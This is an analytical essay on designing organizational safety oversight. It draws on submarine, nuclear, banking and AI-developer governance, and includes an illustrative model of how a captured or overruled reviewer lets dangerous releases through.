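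An experiment with strangers is only a rough guide to organizations. The students had no assigned duties and couldn't talk to one another, and Darley and Latané suggest that communication might counteract the diffusion. Colleagues can talk, and they usually know who is in charge. People also often intervene in real conflicts. The podcast Skeptoid describes a study of video from three places in which somebody stepped in during about 90 percent of public conflicts, and was more likely to when more people were around. But employees have reasons to keep quiet that the students lacked, because reporting a hazard may hold up a friend's work or annoy the boss who writes their appraisal. The experiment makes it plausible that diffusion of responsibility is one cause of silence at work, but it doesn't show how often it is the cause.

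If diffusion of responsibility is the problem, the remedy is to name one person who must act, and that person could just as well be a line manager. Holmstrom and Milgrom also favour a single owner, but because of risk. Someone whose pay depends on an uncertain result wants compensation for the risk, so in their model it is never best to make two people's pay depend on the same task, because the employer then pays for that risk twice. Giving all 2,000 employees of a company a bonus when the accident rate falls is the same mistake on a larger scale. However, the model assumes that a second person adds only more of the same effort, so it leaves out the chance that she will notice something the first person missed.

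### Many hands

Shared responsibility makes it hard to decide whom to blame after a disaster. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called this the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is difficult to hold any one of them morally responsible. He rejected the usual answers, which are to blame whoever is at the top or to blame everyone together, and preferred to ask what each person caused and whether that person acted in ignorance or under compulsion. Braham and van Hees (2009), however, argue in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* that people who find a shortfall in individual responsibility conclude this too quickly, mainly because of their method.

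Thompson (2017) later applied the idea to the design of organizations in *Designing Responsibility*. He points out that the harm from an oil spill or a banking crisis can exceed what investigators can fairly blame on individuals' combined mistakes. He adds that "if everyone is responsible, no one is likely to do anything about it". His remedy is to appoint particular people in advance to watch for flaws in the organization's structure and to correct them or recommend corrections. If they neglect this work, everyone will know whom to hold responsible, even when many other people contributed to the disaster.

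Thompson thinks adding this duty to existing job descriptions is not enough. He wants new offices whose members do nothing but oversight, and he admits the irony of adding more people to solve the problem of many hands. The offices also need real powers. After the September 11 attacks, a national commission proposed a new director to coordinate American intelligence, but the government created the post without the necessary authority over budgets and staff.

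The overseers should be independent and know the organization well. Thompson's example is the US agency that regulated offshore drilling before BP's 2010 blowout. The agency had to both promote drilling and ensure that it was safe. Some of its officials were corrupt, but Thompson thinks promotion would probably have overshadowed safety even without corruption. This looks like the superintendent's problem at the scale of a government agency, since barrels of oil are easier to count than blowouts that didn't happen. After the blowout, the government split the agency into three parts.

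Splitting the agency did not end the regulators' ties to the oil companies. People who know enough to regulate drilling often come from the industry and move in the same circles. Overseers also learn much of what they need to know from friends inside the industry, so making them more independent tends to leave them less informed. Thompson suggests adding a citizens' advisory council whose members would be more willing to challenge the experts. He recognizes that this approach can lead to endless layers of oversight, and he prefers bodies at the same level with different tasks and rules for settling conflicts between them.

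The most serious objection to a separate safety organization is capture, in which a reviewer comes to share the interests of those under review. Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, model the same danger in government, where a regulator may come to side with the company it regulates. One of their remedies is to reduce what the company stands to gain from a friendly ruling. Inside a company, the equivalent would be a smaller bonus for launching on time, which the multitask model also supports. A separate reviewer will find it easier to stay independent if the line team has less to gain from winning her over. But capture is at least as great a danger for safety staff inside the line team, because they may have to resist their own boss.

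### Responsibility without control

Telling workers that safety is everyone's job can also change who gets blamed. Gray (2009), in *Responsibilization Strategy of Health and Safety*, examined a Canadian system in which regulators ticket individual workers for safety violations. Health and safety law had traditionally targeted employers and protected workers, but ticketing made workers potential offenders too. Gray argues that this burden falls most heavily on workers because they face the unsafe conditions. Safety rights formally give workers power, but he finds that others have often used those rights against them.

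Suppose a supervisor tells a machine operator to run a metal press that has lost its guard, and the operator has a legal right to refuse dangerous work. If she refuses, she may quarrel with her supervisor and lose shifts. If she runs the press and injures her hand, the company can ask why she didn't refuse. She doesn't control the budget that would pay for a guard, and she had no say in choosing the press. Fining her might make her more careful about where she puts her hands, but it wouldn't give the people who control the budget a reason to buy a guard.

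Workers control some hazards, and a ticket may be fair when a worker forgets to clip on her harness. Gray also studied how regulators enforce the law, not what happens when companies close their safety departments. Safety staff can put the burden on workers too, as Borys's Australian survey suggests. A separate office would help the press operator only if it could take her complaint past her supervisor and had a say in which presses the company buys or whether an unguarded one may run.

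## The case for embedded staff who answer to someone else

A company can put its safety specialists inside the line teams without giving line managers power over them. Operators and their managers stay responsible for running the plant safely. The specialist works beside them every day, reads the same logs and goes to the same morning meeting, but someone outside the plant appraises her, sets her pay, funds her tests and backs her when she stops a unit. At Alder, an imaginary company that works this way, the specialist hears about a new pump while the plant manager is still choosing it, and the manager can't cut her pay for objecting to it.

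This design has weak points. The specialist belongs to two groups, and the colleagues she works beside would rather she didn't stop the unit. Her boss works elsewhere, may know little about her work, and may judge her on whatever is easy to count from a distance. The US Navy, American nuclear plants and large banks have all used versions of this design for years, and it failed badly in the banks.

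### Three offices and a submarine

On 10 April 1963 the American submarine Thresher sank during a deep test dive with 129 people aboard. The Navy doesn't know the exact cause, but it thinks a pipe joint failed and flooded the engine room, salt water shorted out electrical equipment and shut down the reactor, and ice then blocked the system for blowing water out of the ballast tanks. Sullivan (2003), in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, told Congress that during Thresher's last stay in a shipyard, inspectors tried a new ultrasonic test on 145 of its roughly 3,000 brazed pipe joints, on the understanding that the tests would not delay the vessel. Fourteen percent of the tested joints were substandard. At that rate, more than 400 joints on the submarine may have been substandard.

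Within two months the Navy set up a programme called SUBSAFE. It covers only the parts that keep water out of a submarine or let it recover if water gets in. Other programmes deal with fire, weapons and the reactor. Everyone who works on the SUBSAFE parts has duties under the programme. Workers must know whether it covers the job they are doing, and they sign for what they did. In the annual training, staff listen to a two-minute recording of a submarine's hull collapsing, and the trainers remind them that people were dying as it happened.

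The Navy does not rely on that sense of duty alone. It certifies a submarine only on "objective quality evidence", meaning records such as weld forms, test results and approved exceptions. People independent of the work review these records. If the record of a weld is missing, the Navy has no basis for certifying it, however good the welder was.

Three offices at the command that builds and maintains the Navy's ships share authority over submarine safety. The program manager runs a submarine's construction or overhaul and answers for its cost, schedule and compliance with the SUBSAFE rules. The technical authority sets the technical requirements, and its engineers, each with a formal warrant for a particular subject, decide whether to accept a departure from them. The Submarine Safety and Quality Assurance Office manages the SUBSAFE program and audits the organizations that do the work, including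 headquarters. When a submarine is ready, the program manager presents the evidence to a senior official with the other two offices present, and any of the three can stop the process until the problem is resolved.

Suppose a shipyard has fitted a valve without the certificate for its metal, and sea trials start on Monday. The program manager may think, perhaps rightly, that the valve is fine, but he can't waive the requirement. A warranted engineer can, after weighing the risk. Even if she does, the safety office can still hold up certification because of a missing weld record on the pipe next to the valve. In the oil company that Monteiro and colleagues studied, the site manager who wanted the well work finished also approved doing it without a flare.

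The safety office is independent of the program manager, but it sits within the Navy's Undersea Warfare Directorate. The head of that directorate also certifies submarines after major overhauls, and so has an interest in getting them back to sea.

Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost sixteen submarines to causes other than combat, about one every three years. At that rate it would have lost about thirteen in the next forty years. It lost one, Scorpion, in 1968, which had no SUBSAFE certificate. We can't tell from this record how much the separate offices contributed, because the Navy also changed its design rules, its control of materials and its testing. The safety office became an independent organization only in September 1985, more than halfway through those forty years.

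Later events are better evidence for the office. Its audits found discrepancies in SUBSAFE work, and a number of components had failed. The Navy's chief engineer then had experienced outsiders review the work. They found that past success had made people complacent and that people had begun to treat standards as goals rather than requirements. The auditors don't deserve all the credit, since the Navy had already ordered an evaluation of the whole programme in 1984. Sullivan, whose own office set the technical requirements, also had reason to present the system well. But the review found a decline that the loss record could not have shown, because no certified submarine had sunk.

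Such a system also needs many experts. From 1998 the Navy hired more than 1,000 engineers for a net gain of 300, and Sullivan told Congress that he still worried about having enough to oversee construction and maintenance properly. NASA later followed the Navy's example and set up its own technical authority, with funding and reporting lines outside its projects (*Formal Dissent and Technical Authority*, NASA, 2023).

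### The welder and the inspector

The American nuclear industry teaches its workers that everyone is personally responsible for nuclear safety. Its plants are also subject to the federal rule on quality assurance, Criterion I of Appendix B to 10 CFR Part 50. As quoted in a Nuclear Regulatory Commission presentation (NRC, 2009), the rule defines quality assurance as two jobs: making sure that a plant has a quality programme and carries it out, and verifying, by checks, audits and inspections, that people have done safety-related work correctly. A welder who takes pride in a sound weld is doing neither job, so someone else has to check the weld.

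The people who verify must be free to identify problems, propose solutions and confirm that somebody has carried them out. But the rule makes them independent of cost and schedule only "when opposed to safety considerations", which narrows the protection considerably. A plant can still refuse its inspectors a second ultrasonic machine this year, and the protection applies only if somebody recognizes that saving the money conflicts with safety. Federal rules on storing spent nuclear fuel impose the same requirement in almost the same words.

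NQA-1, a quality standard for nuclear facilities, goes further. In the text reproduced by EFCOG, a group of contractors to the US Department of Energy, quality staff can make sure that processing, installing or using a defective item is restricted until someone decides what to do about it. An inspector who finds a porous weld can therefore keep the next crew from burying it in concrete. This power is much smaller than the power to shut down a reactor, so an inspector may find it easier to use. These provisions don't prevent her from sharing a site office with the welders.

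The nuclear plants show that a company can tell everyone they are responsible for safety and still pay some people to check. We can't tell from them how much the checking adds, because every American plant has to follow the rule and there is no comparison group. The Department of Energy, which has contractors run its nuclear sites, took the same position in 2003, when one of its officials said that safety was an integral part of all the department's work and that it did not rely solely on its contractors' own assurance programmes.

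Naval Reactors, the organization in charge of the Navy's nuclear propulsion plants, has done without a separate safety office. NASA and the Navy began comparing how they managed safety in August 2002, starting with the SUBSAFE study in NASA's *NNBE Interim Report* (2002) and then turning to Naval Reactors. According to NASA's *NNBE Progress Report* (2003), Naval Reactors had built safety and quality so thoroughly into its work that a separate office for them was "unnecessary".

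The same report describes the conditions under which Naval Reactors worked without a safety office. A critical decision needed the agreement of the program manager and every technical manager concerned, so several people who did not run a project could each block it. Staff could reach the director quickly. The technical requirements were conservative, and Naval Reactors verified them through audits and reviews. It had worked with the same three main contractors for a long time, and it took great care over recruiting and training. A company that closes its safety office and leaves the decision to a product manager lacks these safeguards, so Naval Reactors is not a precedent for it.

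### Independent and involved

When congressional staff asked Woods how to design a safety organization, he said it should be independent, involved, informed and informative. By independent he meant that it should challenge senior managers' assumptions about risk. An involved organization takes part in some everyday decisions, such as granting waivers, reviewing whether a system is ready, and deciding what counts as an anomaly. An informed one investigates how people actually do the work, which may differ from the procedures. An informative one uses that knowledge to show managers where they have misjudged a risk, and to decide where to spend money on reducing risk.

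Woods points out that these requirements conflict, and the conflict between independence and involvement is the hardest to manage. Suppose a safety engineer spends two years helping a team design a pressure vessel. She knows the vessel better than any visiting reviewer could, but she also argued for its pressure limit, so she has her own judgement to defend when a test suggests that the limit is too high. A reviewer who arrives for the final meeting has no such stake, but probably doesn't know which test to ask about.

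Woods warns that a seat among the top managers can leave safety staff disconnected from operations, and that managers who feel threatened may keep them busy counting things that don't matter. He therefore wants a "quasi-independent" group, close enough to know what is going on and separate enough to question it, and he expects its relations with management to be tense at best. He doesn't say how to tell whether the balance is right.

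Having someone other than the plant manager set the specialist's pay solves only part of the problem. It protects her from the manager's pressure, but her friendships and earlier advice can still bias her judgment. The Navy divides the work between two groups. Engineers who are deeply involved in the technical decisions set the requirements and rule on exceptions, while auditors who didn't make those decisions check the records. No single office has to be both fully independent and fully involved. A smaller organization could do something similar by having a specialist from another site review any design the local specialist helped produce.

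Woods finds support for overlapping offices in the work of Elinor Ostrom, who studied how people manage fisheries and irrigation water. Ostrom found that overuse was not inevitable, contrary to the usual theory that users will ruin a shared resource unless a higher authority commands them to hold back. She also found that several authorities with overlapping powers, none in sole command, could manage a resource well. Woods compares an organization's safety margin to a fishery, with each line manager under pressure using up a little of it. The analogy is imperfect because a safety margin, unlike a fisherman's catch, can shrink for years without anyone noticing.

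### Three lines in a bank

Banks have a version of this arrangement called the three lines of defence. The first line is the traders and lenders who take risks and are responsible for them. The second is the risk and compliance staff who advise them, set limits and monitor what they do. The third is the internal auditors, who check the other two lines and report to the board. According to *Three lines of defence*, the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, expects banks to define responsibilities this way.

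Suppose a lending team wants to lend £50 million to a property developer and must judge whether he can repay. A credit officer from the risk department, who may sit on the same floor, asks what happens if property prices fall by a third. A year later an auditor samples loans to check whether anyone asked such questions and whether the answers changed anything.

Many British banks had this structure when they failed in 2008, or soon claimed to have it, and their regulators encouraged it. The UK's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards concluded in *Changing banking for good* (2013) that the three lines appeared to have promoted "a wholly misplaced sense of security". Responsibilities had become blurred, and risk, compliance and audit staff lacked the status to challenge the people who brought in the money. In much of the system, people followed the process without using judgement. This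 is the strongest evidence against relying on embedded staff with outside bosses, because the banks had the right reporting lines on paper.

At HBOS, a British bank that collapsed in the 2008 financial crisis, the organization chart made risk staff look more independent than they were. The central risk department had lower status than the divisions it was meant to restrain. Bright Law's *HBOS, a manual for bad banking* describes a series of group risk directors who had little experience of running a risk function and knew that their hopes of promotion lay elsewhere in the bank. Such a director formally reports to someone outside the lending divisions, but his next job may depend on them. The Bank of England's *HBOS summary and recommendations* found that neither the board nor the control functions had effectively challenged the executives.

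The Parliamentary Commission wanted the lines kept apart and the people in them better protected, rather than the work handed back to the traders. It said a bank should need the agreement of its non-executive directors, who sit on the board but don't run the bank, to dismiss its chief risk officer or its heads of compliance and internal audit. One named director should be personally responsible for protecting each of them. The Commission also approved of risk and compliance staff having a say in the appraisal of traders and lenders, but warned against traders and lenders having a say in theirs. It still insisted that everyone in a bank was responsible for following the rules, so that nobody could leave that to the compliance department.

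In one respect, these recommendations count against the embedded design. The Commission thought that compliance staff who helped to develop a product would find it harder to control later, and that blurring the two roles could let front-line staff escape responsibility for risk. Advocates of embedding have good reasons for involving specialists early, but the banks' experience suggests that someone who wasn't involved should also check the product at the end. The Commission also thought that "mere organisational change" of the kind it recommended was very unlikely to be enough without scrutiny from regulators.

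The banks' failures show that the three lines can exist on paper and do very little, but not that banks without them would have done better. The Commission didn't make that comparison. A paper system does harm when it makes a board or regulator relax. Nobody has measured how often that happens, but the Commission heard enough evidence to think it had happened in British banking.

Banks kept the model anyway. FMSB, a standards body for the wholesale financial markets, calls it "a force for good" in *3 Lines Model and Risk Register* (2023), but lists common problems, including knowledge stuck in separate departments, disputes over who is accountable, and duplicated work. An inquiry into Commonwealth Bank of Australia, published by the regulator APRA (2018), found that the bank's risk staff concentrated on financial risks, and that poor systems for operational risk and compliance weakened their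 warnings about other risks. Those warnings were easier to ignore because the bank had suffered no large losses from such risks. Complacency had spread through the bank from the top, much as it had through the Navy's submarine programme by 1985.

### The same model for AI companies

Jonas Schuett, a researcher on AI governance, suggested in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022) that companies developing AI should borrow the model. His *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) argued for the auditors in particular, because dangerous abilities can appear in a new model unpredictably and go unnoticed, and it is hard to stop a model from causing harm after its release. Schuett also thought that the leading developers did not seem to follow best practices in governing risk. An internal auditor would check whether the company's way of testing was likely to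 find dangerous abilities, without repeating the tests herself, and would tell the board if it wasn't.

Schuett acknowledges that internal audit slows things down, that senior managers can capture it, and that it helps only if the auditors can recognize a practice that doesn't work. The last drawback is a bigger problem for an AI company than for a bank, because a bank's auditors can check its lending practices against long records of which borrowers defaulted, but there are almost no catastrophes to compare with the results of tests for catastrophic misuse.

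The European Union has since included a similar division of labour in its 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* assumes that only about 5 to 15 companies will fall under it. Each signatory must write a framework that describes, among other things, who is responsible for assessing and reducing the most serious risks. Measure 8.1 lists four kinds of responsibility, and the Code describes an arrangement that would satisfy the measure.

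| Responsibility | Who holds it in the Code's arrangement | Nearest equivalent in a bank |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A committee of the board, or a similar independent body | The board's risk committee |
| Ownership | Executives in charge of research or products | Traders and lenders |
| Support and monitoring | An executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not run research or products | Risk and compliance staff |
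| Assurance | Internal audit or its equivalent, with outside assessors where appropriate | Internal auditors |

Under this arrangement, the people who build a model own its risks, as supporters of integration want, and the executive who monitors those risks has no model to ship. But her salary and budget can still depend on a chief executive who has promised a release date. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), which compares the Code with companies' own policies, Measure 4.2 has signatories decide whether to proceed based on whether they judge the risk acceptable. Neither measure gives the monitoring executive a veto.

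A company can also meet much of this requirement on paper without changing how it works. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has published an example, *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), that any company may copy for free. It includes a section on defining and allocating responsibility for risk. Such a template is useful to a company that intends to follow it, but an outsider reading the result would still need to ask, as in the HBOS case, where the monitoring executive expects her next promotion to come from.

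### Where the positions part

Nearly all supporters of integration, a separate office or embedded staff want line teams to own their risks and specialists to hear about decisions early. They disagree about three matters of fact.

The case depends partly on whether pressure for output distorts a line team's judgement of risk. Kraft's team thought that the shuttle's workers kept it safe because they cared about the astronauts. If that is generally true, an adviser without power may be all that a team needs. The multitask model predicts that a bonus for output will draw effort away from safety even when people care about it. Woods also claims that people under pressure gradually lose sight of the risk itself. A company could change the incentives of a manager who knowingly takes a risk, and it wouldn't need a safety office to do that. But a different bonus won't help a manager notice a danger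 she no longer sees, so she needs someone else to look for it.

Another question is whether separating safety specialists from line teams loses more information than it protects. Line teams may hold things back from an outsider. But a specialist who works for the plant manager may learn everything and report only what he wants his superiors to hear. Embedding her under an outside boss assumes that sitting with the team will get her the information and that the outside boss will let her pass it on. This fails if the team comes to see her as a spy. A company could check by comparing how many hazards people report, and how many of those reports reach headquarters, before and after it moves its specialists.

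The remaining dispute is whether a weak separate office is better than none. Someone could accept everything Holmstrom, Milgrom and Woods say about incentives and still want to close an office that has no budget, no stop authority and no prospect of getting either, because they think it reassures the board and protects nobody. The argument for keeping it is that even a weak office has records, trained people and somewhere to take a complaint, all of which are slow to rebuild after an accident. The Parliamentary Commission faced this choice with the banks' risk departments and chose to strengthen them, but it could ask Parliament and the regulators to make the banks comply. A safety manager whose chief executive is about to dissolve her department has no such backing, and she may have to decide whether a department that can't stop anything is worth defending.

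## How much a second reviewer adds, in numbers

Whether a weak safety department is worth defending depends partly on how many dangers it would catch. A small model shows what affects that number. Its figures are made up for illustration, so the result matters less than how much it changes when one of them does.

### One team and one reviewer

Suppose a company writes the software for insulin pumps, and the line team that writes each new version decides whether it is safe to release. Some versions contain a fault that could harm a patient, and the team mistakenly clears 10 percent of those, so its miss rate is *a* = 0.10. A separate reviewer then examines every version the team has cleared and can block it. On her own, she would miss 20 percent of the dangerous versions, so her miss rate is *b* = 0.20. A higher miss rate is plausible for her because she didn't write the software.

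If their mistakes are independent, she is as likely to miss a fault the team missed as one it caught. A dangerous version then reaches patients only when both miss the fault, which happens 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02, or 2 percent, of the time. Adding her cuts the number of dangerous versions that reach patients by four-fifths, even though she misses faults twice as often as the team.

That result relies heavily on independence. A captured reviewer may simply follow the team, because she trusts them or because her next job depends on them. Let *r* be the chance that she does this with any given version. The rest of the time, she does her own review and misses 20 percent. The chance that a dangerous version gets out is now:

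*a* × (*r* + (1 − *r*) × *b*)

If she follows the team half the time, the chance that both miss the problem is 0.10 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.06. If she always follows the team, it is 0.10, the same as without her. NASA seems to have come close to this with the shuttle Columbia. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003), safety staff who did not speak up could not provide "checks and balances".

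| Chance that the reviewer follows the team (*r*) | Dangerous versions that get out | Rise in the team's miss rate that would cancel her benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 5 times |
| 0.25 | 4% | 2.5 times |
| 0.5 | 6% | 1.67 times |
| 0.75 | 8% | 1.25 times |
| 1 | 10% | Any rise at all |

Suppose the company has a half-captured reviewer and can afford one improvement. Training that halved her own miss rate would reduce the share of dangerous versions that get out from 6 percent to 5.5 percent. Changing who appraises her would reduce it to 4 percent if that halved the chance that she follows the team. Even if she never made a mistake when she looked for herself, 5 percent would still get out, because half the time she doesn't look.

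In the model, she also has the authority to stop a release. If her pay is protected and she is completely independent, but the head of product overrules half of her objections, 6 percent of the dangerous versions get out. The same share gets out if nobody can overrule her but the company frightens her into agreeing half the time.

### How much carelessness cancels the benefit

Kraft's team complained that checking made people at NASA feel less responsible. In the model, this means the line team misses more dangerous versions because it relies on the reviewer. Suppose the team's miss rate doubles to 20 percent and the reviewer follows the team's judgment half the time. Then 12 percent of dangerous versions get out, compared with 10 percent if there had been no reviewer, so Kraft's team could have been right in principle.

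The reviewer does more good than harm as long as the team's miss rate rises by less than a factor of 1 / (*r* + (1 − *r*) × *b*), because the new miss rate multiplied by the term in brackets must stay below the old rate. With an independent reviewer, the factor is 5. The team's miss rate could quadruple to 40 percent, and patients would still be slightly safer than with the original team and no reviewer. With a half-captured reviewer, the factor is only 1.67. The complaint about carelessness is therefore strongest against a safety office that has already lost its independence, and making the office more independent would address it as well as closing the office would.

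A manager who wants to eliminate the reviewer's job can use the same factor to work out how much the team must improve to be as safe without her. The team would have to cut its own miss rate from 10 percent to 2 percent if she was independent, or to 6 percent if she was half captured. Reaching 6 percent sounds achievable, but reaching 2 percent would take a very large improvement in the team's own checking.

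Most integrations keep the reviewer but move her. Suppose she follows the team a quarter of the time before the move, and three-quarters of the time once she reports to its manager. The share of dangerous versions that get out then doubles from 4 to 8 percent, unless the team's own miss rate halves. It might halve if the case for integration is right, but someone proposing the move should be able to explain what would halve it.

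### Guards who rely on other guards

Much of the literature on how extra protection can backfire is about nuclear security. After the September 11 attacks, American nuclear sites hurried to add guards. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that this could increase the risks it was meant to reduce, because people don't behave like the spare components that engineers call redundancy.

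In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan explains Sagan's three ways that redundancy can fail. The first is a common-mode error, in which an added part introduces a fault that disables the whole system. A second engine helps an aircraft if the first one stops, but each extra engine could also catch fire and bring the aircraft down. Similarly, an extra guard could be a terrorist, and a software reviewer could demand a last-minute change that introduces a new fault. The second is social shirking, a form of Darley and Latané's diffusion of responsibility, in which each guard makes less effort because others are on duty. The third is overcompensation, in which people who feel safer take bigger risks.

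Sagan used assumed numbers to illustrate shirking, in which guards rely on one another and become less effective. Bunn (2004) examined the numbers in a reply, *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*. In Sagan's example, a lone guard is 75 percent effective, and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. If effectiveness means each guard's independent chance of stopping an attack, two guards stop 84 percent of attacks, three stop about 83 percent, five stop 56 percent, and six stop none.

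Bunn made one small change, having each new guard reduce the others' effectiveness by 15 percent of its current value instead of 15 percentage points. The total then peaks at about 92 percent with five guards and declines slowly without collapsing. If each new guard reduces the others' effectiveness by only 5 percent, the total quickly approaches 100 percent and stays there for any plausible number of guards. Bunn found no public data that would show which curve is right, but he thought the collapse implausible because many facilities around the world employ large numbers of guards.

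The disagreement matters less than it seems for a company deciding whether to have one independent reviewer, because the second guard helps on all of these curves. Even on Sagan's assumptions, adding a second guard raises each guard's miss rate only 1.6 times, from 25 percent to 40 percent. The first guard's miss rate would have to rise 2.5 times to cancel the benefit of an independent second guard who misses 40 percent. The second guard would do harm only if he copied the first more than about 37 percent of the time. Shirking is a better argument against the fifth checker than against the second, and Kraft's team, which was looking at thousands of checkers, had a better case than a company that wants to remove its only reviewer.

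The model also covers overcompensation. If the pump programmers attempt riskier features because they expect the reviewer to catch any problem, the number of dangerous versions rises before anyone checks them. The break-even factor applies to the two effects multiplied together. If the team produces 30 percent more dangerous versions and also misses 30 percent more of them, changes that would each be hard to notice on their own, the combined factor is 1.69, just enough to cancel the benefit of a half-captured reviewer.

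Ghaffarzadegan built a computer simulation of a guard force from Sagan's three hypotheses. Common-mode error made the system backfire. Shirking wasted effort and made the common-mode problem worse. Overcompensation caused no backfire by itself but left the system more vulnerable to one. This is weak support for Sagan, because the simulation assumes that a site's ability to vet and supervise guards stays fixed however many it hires, which makes infiltration bound to grow. Apostolakis (2004), in *Redundancy and nuclear security*, thought that redundancy in Sagan's sense had little relevance to the subject. A guard can't necessarily do the whole job alone, as a spare engine can, so two guards may not be backups for each other. The same caution applies to safety staff, since someone who checks the pump's battery is not a second reviewer of its dosing software.

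Adding people can also make each person more effective. Bunn cites interviews in which guards at some American nuclear plants said they would probably run if terrorists attacked, because they would be hopelessly outgunned. With enough colleagues to have a chance of winning, they might stay and fight. For a similar reason, a lone safety officer may give in to a room of engineers with a promised launch date, and two colleagues who agree with her could make that less likely.

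### The price in false alarms

A second reviewer also blocks some safe versions. Suppose the team wrongly holds back 5 percent of safe versions and the reviewer wrongly holds back 10 percent of those the team clears. A safe version goes out only if both clear it, which happens 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5 percent of the time. The company now holds back 14.5 percent of its safe versions, almost three times as many as before. This may also hurt patients if one of those versions would have made the pump more accurate.

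Whether a second reviewer is worthwhile depends on how common dangerous versions are. If 10 in every 1,000 are dangerous, then for every 1,000 versions an independent reviewer stops on average 0.8 dangerous ones that the team had cleared and holds up 94 safe ones, or about 118 safe versions for every dangerous one. Leaving her salary aside, she is worth having if one dangerous version does more harm than 118 needless delays, which is probably true for an insulin pump but not for a crossword app. If only one version in 10,000 is dangerous, she holds up nearly 12,000 safe versions for every dangerous one she stops, and she might not be worth having even for an insulin pump.

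Capture doesn't change this ratio. A half-captured reviewer catches half as many dangerous versions and holds up half as many safe ones, so the company blocks only 9.75 percent of its safe versions. Her managers see every delay, but a dangerous version that gets out may do no visible harm for years. A company that judges its safety office by how rarely it delays a release will therefore tend to be more pleased with the office as it becomes captured.

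Heimann's *Understanding the Challenger Disaster* (1993) studies NASA before and after the accident, using a theory that covers both launching when the shuttle should have waited and delaying for no purpose. Heimann started from the work of Martin Landau, a political scientist who wrote about redundancy in government. Redundancy can take two opposite forms. If a town has two ambulance services and either can answer a call, the second makes it less likely that nobody comes. If a launch needs two signatures, the second makes it less likely that a dangerous shuttle flies, but more likely that a safe one stays on the ground. We therefore can't infer much about an organization's safety from its redundancy without knowing whether one approval is enough.

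Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, studied how an organization's structure affects which of its decision-makers' errors get through. They compared hierarchies, where a project needs approval at each level in turn, with polyarchies, where any of several people can approve a project alone. In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988), they added committees and asked how large each kind of body should be and how much agreement a committee should require, given that every extra evaluation costs something. The pump company could use any of these arrangements. The table assumes that everyone's errors are independent and that any second reviewer is as good as the first.

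| Who has to clear a version | Dangerous versions that get out | Safe versions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The team alone | 10% | 5% |
| Either the team or the reviewer | 28% | 0.5% |
| Both the team and the reviewer | 2% | 14.5% |
| Any two of the team and two reviewers | 7.2% | 1.9% |
| The team and both reviewers | 0.4% | 23% |

The team and the reviewer have the same skills in the second and third rows, yet fourteen times as many dangerous versions get out in the second. The oil company that Monteiro and colleagues studied had drifted into something like the second row when its staff shopped around between two groups of central experts. Having two sources of expert advice gave the staff two chances to get approval.

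The two-out-of-three vote beats the team alone on both counts, because the other two voters usually outvote one person's mistake. But it takes a third person's time and releases more than three times as many dangerous versions as requiring both the team and one reviewer to approve. A company that replaces its safety office's veto with a seat on a committee has made this trade, even if the safety staff and their skills stay the same.

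Companies may also move back and forth between these rows. Heimann (2005), in *Repeated Failures in the Management of High Risk Technologies*, describes organizations trapped in "cycles of failure". The pump company could fall into one. After a patient dies, it adds a reviewer, and for several years it sees only the delays. It relaxes the rule, nothing happens for a while, and then another patient dies. According to Ghaffarzadegan's summary, Weaver and Richardson (2006) similarly found that competing pressures on the people who set a security system's sensitivity can make its threshold swing up and down.

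### What the model omits

Two reviewers can miss the same faults without copying each other, because some faults are hard for anyone to find. Suppose half the dangerous versions have obvious faults and half have subtle ones. The team misses 2 percent of the obvious faults and 18 percent of the subtle ones, and the reviewer misses 4 percent and 36 percent. Their averages are still 10 and 20 percent, but 3.3 percent of dangerous versions are now released instead of 2 percent. A reviewer who uses different tests from the team's will help more than one who repeats them, even if her tests are slightly worse on average.

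The model also treats the miss rates as fixed, although people choose how hard to work. *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (Ting, 2003) makes the same criticism of earlier research on redundancy in government. In Ting's own model, an official decides how many agents to give a task to, and the agents choose their own effort and may not share the official's goals. A pump team on a bonus for fast releases might check less carefully once it learned how much the reviewer catches. The reviewer might do the same once she learned how good the team was. If both miss rates rose, more problems would get past both checks than the model predicts.

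The model covers only the point of release, so it leaves out the benefit of a specialist who talks the team out of a bad design a year earlier. This unfairly favours the separate reviewer. On the other side, the model assumes that the reviewer sees whatever the team sees and that every dangerous version does equal harm. The percentages therefore understate the value of a reviewer who rarely catches anything but catches the one fault that would kill thousands.

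A company could measure some of these numbers instead of guessing them. Bunn notes that American nuclear sites already stage mock attacks with weapons similar to laser tag, and he suggests using the results to learn how a guard force's size affects its performance. The pump company could plant known faults in 200 versions, then give the reviewer 100 with a note that the team has cleared them and 100 with no note. If she misses the faults in 60 of the first group and 20 of the second, her own miss rate is 0.20, and the chance that she follows the team is (0.60 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) = 0.5.

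Bunn suggests that someone independent of the guards design such tests, because guards are unlikely to take seriously the idea that they shirk. He also notes that the guards know when a test is under way, which probably makes shirking look rarer than it is. The pump reviewer would likewise be more careful than usual if she suspected that the versions on her desk were a test.

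## NASA's 1990s restructuring and the loss of Columbia

Between 1986 and 2003, NASA expanded its safety organization, then shrank it and put part of it under the managers whose work it checked. The expansion followed the loss of Challenger in 1986, when NASA created a headquarters safety office and added safety staff throughout the shuttle program. After the loss of Columbia in 2003, investigators examined the result in detail, though nobody had planted faults in the shuttle to measure how often its safety reviewers simply followed the engineers.

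### The Kraft report

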